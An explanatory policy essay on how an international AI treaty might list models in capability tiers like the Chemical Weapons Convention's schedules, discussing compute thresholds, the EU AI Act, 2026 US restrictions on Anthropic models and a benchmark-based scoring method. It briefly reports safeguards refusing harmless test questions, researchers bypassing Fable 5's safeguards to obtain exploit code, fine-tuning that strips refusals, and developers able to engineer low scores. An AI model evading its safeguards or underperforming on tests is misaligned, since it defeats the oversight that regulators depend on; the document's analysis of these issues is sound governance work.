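# Listing AI Models by Capability Tier in an International Treaty

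## What a treaty schedule is, and what it would mean to list AI models

A treaty schedule is an annex that lists the things a treaty controls and sorts them into groups, each with its own duties. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its three schedules range from nerve agents, which almost nobody has a peaceful reason to make, to industrial chemicals that factories produce by the thousand tonnes. An international agreement on AI could similarly list trained AI models in tiers according to what they can do. A developer with a model in a stricter tier would have to declare more, protect more and accept more inspections.

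Any AI agreement needs a rule about which systems it covers, and several writers have looked to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for ideas. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a model because it works even where harmful use looks much like legitimate use and producers can easily hide what they do. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the CWC and four other security arrangements for lessons about AI, and finds, among other things, that agreements have to adapt as technology changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points specifically to the CWC's schedules, which classify substances by risk. Whether the schedules would carry over to AI depends on the details of how they work.

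### The three schedules of chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, publishes the criteria for each schedule in its *Annex on Chemicals*. A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it poses a high risk because its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent, it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or it is the ingredient for the final step in making one. States also consider whether it has little or no peaceful use. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are all in Schedule 1.

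Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a "significant" risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. It includes BZ, an incapacitating agent, and various precursors (chemicals used to make others). Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose some risk but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, for instance, were used as war gases and are also ordinary industrial feedstocks. The wording weakens from toxicity that "would" enable use as a weapon in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3. The criteria give no toxicity figure, so states have to use their judgement.

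The duties differ more sharply. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows a state to hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and where inspectors and on-site instruments monitor the work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare anything.

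For Schedules 2 and 3, the duties depend on quantity. A state must declare any plant site that passes a first threshold, and the site becomes open to routine inspection if it passes a second, higher one. The Schedule 3 figures come from Part VIII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps a copy of the annex.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
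|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, all | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration threshold is always a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to the British government guidance *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). Both thresholds apply to the amount a site produced, processed or consumed in any of the past three years, or expects to in the next year. For Schedule 3, only production counts, and only for the past year and the coming one. Schedule 3 inspections last at most 24 hours, compared with 96 for Schedule 2, and the OPCW chooses the sites by weighted random selection. Member states may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the buyer's government certifies the end use, but may trade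 Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other.

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, so the annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Leaving a chemical off the schedules therefore does less harm than it otherwise would. An AI treaty would get the same benefit only if it also contained some kind of general prohibition.

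### How states change the list

An ordinary amendment to the CWC is very hard to pass. Under *Article XV* of the convention, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference, a majority of all members must then vote in favour with nobody voting against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the result. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler route:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
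2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands.
4. If any member does object, the conference of all the members decides at its next session.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

The first chemicals added to the schedules by this route were the Novichoks, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. They are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok that was not yet on any schedule to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death.

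On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. Russia had proposed five families of its own, but the Council did not adopt that proposal because many delegations doubted that the fifth family met the criteria. On 9 April, a few days before the first 90-day window closed, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian one, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. The four proposing states then consulted, and in September Russia submitted a modified text, which became the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November,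 and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

That is nearly twenty months from the first proposal, and it would have taken about a year without the objections. This is quick for a treaty, and the governments involved were accusing each other over the attack that prompted the change, but it looks slow for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a list that takes twenty months to change could fall behind by far more than the gap between the two leading countries.

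### Models, weights, compute and tests

A trained AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers start with random numbers and let a training process adjust them repeatedly until the model does well on enormous amounts of text and other data. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

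Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is somewhat below 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs in its more heavily regulated class. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, which makes it attractive for a treaty. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Finke notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable under the cap.

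People often test what a model can do by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can measure something narrower than its name suggests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, checks whether a model has hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators should also test what models can do, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors and still be unable to design a workable synthesis.

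Scores also depend on elicitation, which is everything the tester does to bring out a model's best performance, including the wording of the prompts, the tools, any fine-tuning and the computing time. A model that fails to fix a fault in a large program when it must answer at once may well succeed if it can run the program, read the error messages and make fifty attempts. The weights are identical in both cases, so the score describes the model together with its test set-up.

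### Where chemicals and models differ

A schedule has to identify the items on it, attach duties to them, and be open to amendment. Duties are the part that carries over most easily, since a treaty can require developers to declare, guard and open up a model to inspectors much as chemical plants do with a precursor. Amendment could even be somewhat easier than for chemicals. If a tier has a general description, a new model can fall into it without any vote, and states would need the amendment procedure only to change the description or the duties. (They have changed duties under the CWC as well. Since 1999, tiny shipments of saxitoxin for medical diagnosis no longer need 30 days' notice.)

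Chemicals are easier to identify than AI models. A chemical has a fixed structure that any competent laboratory can identify, as the OPCW's laboratories did with the Salisbury agent while it was still unlisted. CWC entries can therefore define whole families of chemicals by structure, and often do. One entry covers sarin and many related chemicals, including some that perhaps nobody has ever made. When the Western states proposed listing the two Novichok families, neither had a known number in the standard chemical registry, but the proposal could still define them precisely.

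A model's file also has a fixed identity, in the narrow sense that software can compute a short fingerprint of it to show whether two copies match exactly. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint without changing the model's abilities. Nobody can reliably infer those abilities from the weights, whereas a chemist can expect a close relative of sarin to behave like sarin. A treaty would therefore have to rely on test results, which depend on the tools, fine-tuning and computing time that the tester allows.

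Under the CWC, states argue about danger when they decide whether to list a family of chemicals, which can be contentious, as the dispute over Russia's fifth family shows. After that, an inspector only has to establish which molecule is in the sample. If a treaty listed AI models by capability tier, somebody would have to judge the danger of every new model, and possibly judge an old model again whenever better tools for it came out.

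AI models are also hard to limit by quantity because their weights are easy to copy. The CWC can set thresholds in kilograms and tonnes because a large stock of a chemical is more dangerous than a small one and takes an industrial plant to produce. A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and a thousand copies cost little more to store than one. Running a thousand copies at once does take a lot of chips, so the computing power available for running a model is probably the closest equivalent to tonnage.

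Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They think AI fits poorly with treaties that limit capabilities states can define and monitor, and that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions people let it shape. If so, even measuring the model perfectly would miss most of the danger. This argument seems more convincing for AI in nuclear command systems than for a model that could help almost anyone build a biological weapon. The CWC also offers a partial answer, since its general ban deals with intentions and its schedules only have to direct inspections.

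### An illustrative schedule

The three-tier schedule below is invented for illustration. Tier 1 is the strictest, following the CWC's numbering, whereas AI companies' own safety frameworks usually give stricter levels higher numbers. "Uplift" means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The listed hazards are biological weapons, cyber attacks on essential services, and AI research that runs without human direction.

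| Tier | What a model in this tier can do, at its best in testing | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Carry out most of the work in one of the listed hazards with little human help | No release. The developer may train and run the model only at approved sites, for agreed purposes such as defence or safety research, under continuous international monitoring. The weights stay on site. |
| Tier 2 | Give people with ordinary technical training a large uplift in one of the listed hazards | The developer declares the model before release, lets international testers repeat the main tests, guards the weights to an agreed standard and transfers them only within member states. |
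| Tier 3 | Do a broad range of skilled professional work, with little uplift in the listed hazards | The developer declares the model, its training compute and its test results every year. Inspectors check a random sample of declarations. |

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds little uplift, declares it in Tier 3 and publishes the weights. Six months later, an outside group fine-tunes it on specialist data and connects it to biological design software, and people with ordinary training can now get much further with it than before. The modified model fits the description of Tier 2, but it is too late to impose the duty to guard the weights, because thousands of people already have the original file. A drum of phosgene does not gain new capabilities after it is declared, and it cannot be copied.

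People who want an AI agreement disagree about whether it should contain such a list and what should go on it. Some would rank all models on one general capability scale, built from many benchmarks and divided into tiers. Others want a separate list for each hazard, partly because small specialised models can be dangerous too, as *The LLM Mirage* argues. A treaty could also turn the capability levels in AI companies' existing safety frameworks into a common international scale. Or it could keep two lists, using training compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which duties apply. Still others would control something other than models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that states gather AI chips into declared and monitored facilities.

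## The case for listing models by what they can do

People want a treaty on AI because some models may be able to help somebody make a pathogen, break into a power grid or run AI research without supervision. The amount of compute used to train a model matters only because it helps predict those abilities. The argument for capability tiers is that a treaty should base its duties on the abilities themselves and use compute at most as a sign of them.

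Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, similarly describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the text. Training compute can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, as two hypothetical models show.

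Suppose a film studio trains a model with 300 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, most of them video. At six operations per weight per token, training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model makes convincing footage but cannot write a working computer attack. A security start-up trains a model with 40 billion weights on the same number of tokens, many of them code and worked solutions collected from a stronger model. This takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model can break into company networks by itself. Under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would visit the studio but not the start-up. States could lower the threshold to cover the start-up's model, but they would also cover many more harmless models.

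Better training methods make this problem worse, as Finke's point about compute caps implies. States could keep lowering the cap, but they took nearly twenty months to add the Novichoks to the chemical schedules. A tier for models that greatly help ordinary technicians make biological weapons would not need updating each time training required less compute.

Sparing harmless models is fair, and it also helps persuade states to join a treaty. The CWC probably would not have attracted 193 states if it had treated phosgene, which industry uses in bulk, like sarin. Capability tiers would likewise let a treaty place light duties on most models and heavy ones on a few. A treaty could also impose heavier duties at successive compute thresholds, but danger need not rise in step with compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations might be no better at biology than one trained with 10²⁵, but much better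 at hacking.

These arguments concern what a treaty should regulate, and they would hold even if nobody could measure a model's abilities. Whether states should act on them depends on the tests, which don't have to be perfect. Capability tiers are the better choice if testers misclassify fewer dangerous models than a compute threshold would, at a cost that states will accept.

### How the EU AI Act classifies models

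The nearest legal precedent is the EU AI Act, which applies in 27 countries and has a class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also notify the Commission (the EU's executive), assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

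Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators must establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Exceeding 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change this threshold and add benchmarks as the technology develops.

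The film studio's model is over the threshold, so the studio must notify the European Commission within two weeks (European Commission, *Article 52*, official copy of the law as it stood in July 2026). It can argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the studio can rely on evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The studio bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds its arguments too weak, the model stays in the class.

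The start-up's model is under the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The start-up must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities. If it fails to do so and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model anyway. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement but cannot designate models themselves. A provider that disagrees with a designation under these powers can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

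The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. Three measure what went into the model: the number of weights, the size or quality of the data, and the training compute. Two measure how many people use it, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. One concerns the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences. Only one deals directly with tested ability, covering benchmarks, autonomy, the capacity to learn new tasks, and the tools the model can use.

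The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model because it is popular. That may make sense for a law about the European market, where a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of businesses. It would make less sense in a treaty about weapons, since the start-up's hacking model could do serious damage even if it had only one customer.

### A line that moves with the best models

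Article 3(64) of the Act defines a model's capabilities as high-impact if they equal or surpass those of the leading general-purpose models (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). A European Commission Q&A likewise links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". It isn't clear whether a model that excels only at hacking would count as matching models that excel at nearly everything.

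A bigger problem for a treaty is that this definition sets no fixed level of danger. If every model were harmless, the best of them would still qualify. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would stop qualifying once clearly better models existed, although it would be as dangerous as before. The compute presumption reduces this problem somewhat, because a model's training compute never goes down. An old model above 10²⁵ stays in the class unless its provider successfully argues that it doesn't belong there or the Commission raises the threshold. But the EU still has a fixed threshold for compute and one for capability that moves as models improve, which is roughly the reverse of what the argument for capability tiers supports.

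The moving line also makes it unclear whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Recital 111 calls for adjusting it to reflect better algorithms and hardware. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, legislators who wanted to hold the level of danger constant would lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Legislators who wanted to keep up with the most advanced models would raise it to 10²⁶ if the leading developers were by then using ten times as much compute.

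Defining the class by comparison is reasonable because nobody has experience with the most advanced models and, according to the recital, people may understand a model's full abilities only after it reaches the market. It seems sensible to make developers notify a regulator and look for risks whenever they go beyond what anyone has built before. An outright ban is different because a state would want to know exactly what it was giving up and for how long.

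In a treaty, a line of this kind would also make one country's duties depend on another country's progress. Read literally, a rule for models that match the most advanced would lighten China's duties each time an American company pulled ahead. Finke's estimate puts Chinese models around seven months behind American ones, so the rule could cover the latest American models but miss Chinese models as capable as the American ones it had covered seven months earlier.

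The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a definition that would reduce this problem. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer seven months behind would probably still be covered. But the threshold would keep rising, so a dangerous model would still drop off the list eventually.

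A treaty that banned or tightly restricted some models would do better to describe a fixed ability, as the illustrative schedule does with uplift. It could also use a fixed baseline, for example by covering every model at least as capable as the best one available on a given date. Inspectors would then need lasting access to that older model, or at least to a full record of its test results. They would also need to decide what to do when a new model was better than the older one at biology but worse at hacking.

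### Compute still does most of the work in the EU

An obvious objection to using the EU as a precedent is that its capability test has little practical effect. The Act sets a numerical threshold for compute but none for capability, so developers will count operations to work out how it applies to them. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. California and New York rely on compute even more, defining a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Rijo's explanation for this reliance is that compute is easy to count and hard to fake.

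The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on capability grounds. Some unofficial compliance websites claim that it has, but they are unreliable and no official page supports them. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but no list seems to be public yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and the first enforcement actions without mentioning a designation or a qualified alert.

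The objection is mostly right about current practice, but it is less convincing as an argument that capability rules cannot work, because the EU has barely started to use its own. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, and in November the members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and other hazards. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has commissioned expert reports on how to categorise models by means other than compute (European Commission, 2025), but had not turned them into a numerical capability threshold when the Act's main rules for these models began to apply.

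The structure of the law also matters, even if nobody has used the capability route. A California developer that stays just under 10²⁶ operations knows that its model falls outside the state's definition. In the EU, a developer just under 10²⁵ can still be put in the stricter class if its model is capable enough. It therefore has less reason to design a training run around the threshold, though how much less depends on whether it believes the Commission would act. The EU has shown that 27 governments can agree to make capability the legal test, with compute as evidence for it, but not that regulators can apply the test to a model whose developer disagrees.

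### The American restrictions of 2026

The US government restricted particular models for their capabilities before it had finished setting a threshold. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The announcement led to an executive order on AI security, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a think-tank article critical of the administration. President Trump declined to sign one version on 21 May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported.

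The US president signed a version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders officials to build a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials had until 1 August to define the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold. Under the voluntary scheme, developers would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to selected partners. The order includes a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

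Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

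The government did not publish any test the models had failed. Its letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, obtained code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

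Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, a consistently applied capability rule would have either covered all of those models or, on this evidence, not covered Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can check.

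The government may have had a better reason than the report suggests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards, including small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who saw one minor way around the safeguards might reasonably worry that somebody would find a major one. However, no outside tester had found one, and the government had helped test the safeguards before the release.

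A compute rule would have to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, since they came from the same training. A capability rule could treat them differently, but only if the treaty made clear whether it was listing a set of weights or a service with its safeguards. The distinction matters most if somebody steals the weights, because the separate systems that block dangerous requests may not come with them. It would probably make sense to base the duty to guard the weights on what the model can do without safeguards, and the rules for public access on what users can do with the safeguards in place.

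The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in Fortune (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100 American organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers had tested it. The commerce secretary reportedly said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. Fable 5's underlying capabilities apparently did not change during the ban.

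The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly but less severely. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do before its planned launch on 26 June and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, which draws on press reports. Nobody has publicly identified a test that GPT-5.6 failed in June or passed in July.

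Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not disclose its contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls the June restrictions a de facto licensing scheme and argues for clear rules for restricting a model. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law.

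These episodes give some support for capability tiers. An administration that disliked regulation restricted models within weeks of deciding that they were dangerous, so a treaty that ignored capability would probably not stop governments from acting on it. The episodes also show how easily a capability rule can be left to officials' discretion when nobody publishes the threshold. A government can run such a system at home for a while, but other states could hardly accept treaty duties that depended on a secret American threshold, because they could not tell whether the United States had put its own models in the right tier. Testers may need to keep the exact test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, but the description of each tier would have to be public.

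## The case for one general capability scale

The simplest way to describe a tier is with a single score. States could combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number and attach heavier duties above certain values. Negotiators would still argue about where to draw the lines, but they could settle it once. If a tier instead covered models that give "a large uplift" in biology, they might argue about the word "large" every time a company released a model.

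A general score is also easy to get, because developers already run general benchmarks on most models. Measuring how much a model helps people make a pathogen can require a trial with human volunteers. General benchmark questions contain little dangerous information, so two governments that distrust each other can both run them and compare results.

A single capability scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only slightly higher between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding (0.79), than between benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

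As Epoch AI points out, benchmarks correlate strongly partly because they cover many years of models, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. States would mostly be arguing about models of roughly the same age, for which the correlation is probably weaker.

### The JRC method

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a general score in enough detail for a regulator to copy. They wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, as a way to find the models that match the most advanced ones under the EU AI Act. They leave the choice of threshold to the regulator and take no position on whether the method should decide a model's legal class.

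Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a set of competition maths problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. (They also recommend two tests of longer software and machine-learning work, but the example leaves them out.)

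They combine the four test results with principal component analysis. On a chart with each model's maths score on one axis and its coding score on the other, the points form a long cloud, from models that are bad at both to models that are good at both. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its first principal component. The same calculation works with four tests. Further components capture the remaining differences, for instance between models better at coding and models better at science.

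Hobbhahn and colleagues first rescale each test so that one with widely spread scores does not dominate. The rescaling and the weights then fold into one formula, with each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

combined score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

A score of zero is the average for the models in the sample. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, which makes a one-point difference relatively larger. After the rescaling, the tests count almost equally, between 23% and 26% each. A plain average would therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, and the proposal includes a version of it as a simpler alternative.

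The team ran the tests on 33 models and, for illustration, drew the line at OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine models reached it, counting GPT-4o itself. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.779 |
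| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

Mistral Large fell 0.051 short of the line. GPQA-diamond has a multiplier of 3.27, so scoring about 1.6 percentage points higher on that test alone, or three or four more correct answers out of 198, would have put it over. Mistral Large was also eight points better than GPT-4o at maths and somewhat worse at everything else, so a regulator could have put it above the line by giving maths more weight, without retesting anything.

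The first component explains 69% of the variation between the models, the second 18% and the third 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation but misses almost a third of it. Together, the three components explain 93%, less than the 97% that three components explained in the earlier work on observational scaling laws from which Hobbhahn and colleagues took the method.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came third from bottom

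DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest openly available models in early 2025, but it came 31st out of 33. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and it kept running out of tokens before it got to the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model the company had turned into R1, came fifth with 1.827.

Hobbhahn and colleagues report this failure and describe the table as a proof of concept. Other entries also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, just ahead of OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview. That figure may be one of the statistical estimates the team used to fill a few gaps in the data.

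Anyone who followed AI in 2025 would have noticed that R1 was in the wrong place, but an inspector might miss a similar error with a new model. A developer who wanted a low score could also get one the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to prescribe how to run each test, including the prompts and the number of runs. That would make results easier to reproduce, but if the prescribed token limit were too low, every laboratory would get the same wrong score.

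A similar problem came up in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards refused some harmless test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A treaty that relied on a general score would also need a rule for scoring such questions.

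### Screening and updates

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the proposal has three steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, stop.
2. Run it on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. If it scores below 40% and 45% respectively, stop.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the combined score.

Of the 33 models, 19 would stop at the first step and up to three more at the second. All nine models at or above the line would get through. DeepSeek-R1 would have stopped at the first step, so nobody would have seen its even stranger results on the other tests.

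Running benchmarks costs little by the standards of arms control. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. For a longer test, they would use a subset, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

The regulator would update the whole system every six months, replacing benchmarks that had become too easy, revising the testing instructions and moving the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models. A treaty could keep the threshold fixed instead, since the method works with any reference model.

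States would still need to replace the benchmarks. Even an uncontested change to the chemical schedules takes about a year, so states would probably have to let a technical body choose new benchmarks without their approval each time. That would give the body considerable power, since the choice of benchmarks affects which models are above the threshold.

### Stable rankings and unstable lines

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. There are 528 pairs among 33 models, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs changed order.

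| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on each score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. This seems right for the ranking as a whole, but most of those pairs are far apart, like o3-mini and Llama 2, and would keep their order under almost any test. Disputes under a treaty would mainly be about models close to the line. Noise of 2.5 points on each test shifts the combined score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation), which is more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Removing a benchmark would not have fixed DeepSeek-R1's score either, because all four of its runs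 went badly.

The distances between models on a capability scale can change even when their order hardly does. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling after accounting for improvements in the models. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year. Zhu then dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into models' training data. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.998, but the estimate moved by 0.49 log points a year because the models were spaced differently.

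This is a reason to define a tier by a reference model instead of a number. If the treaty covers every model at least as capable as GPT-4o, the spacing matters much less, since inspectors only have to check whether a model is below GPT-4o. If it covers every model scoring above 2.0, a change of benchmarks could move models into or out of the tier without any change to the models themselves.

### Why four tests wear out

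Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, or of a lower ceiling if some of the official answers are wrong. In 2025 they already thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro was getting close. They considered MATH-level-5 still usable that February, but o3-mini scored 95% on it in their table.

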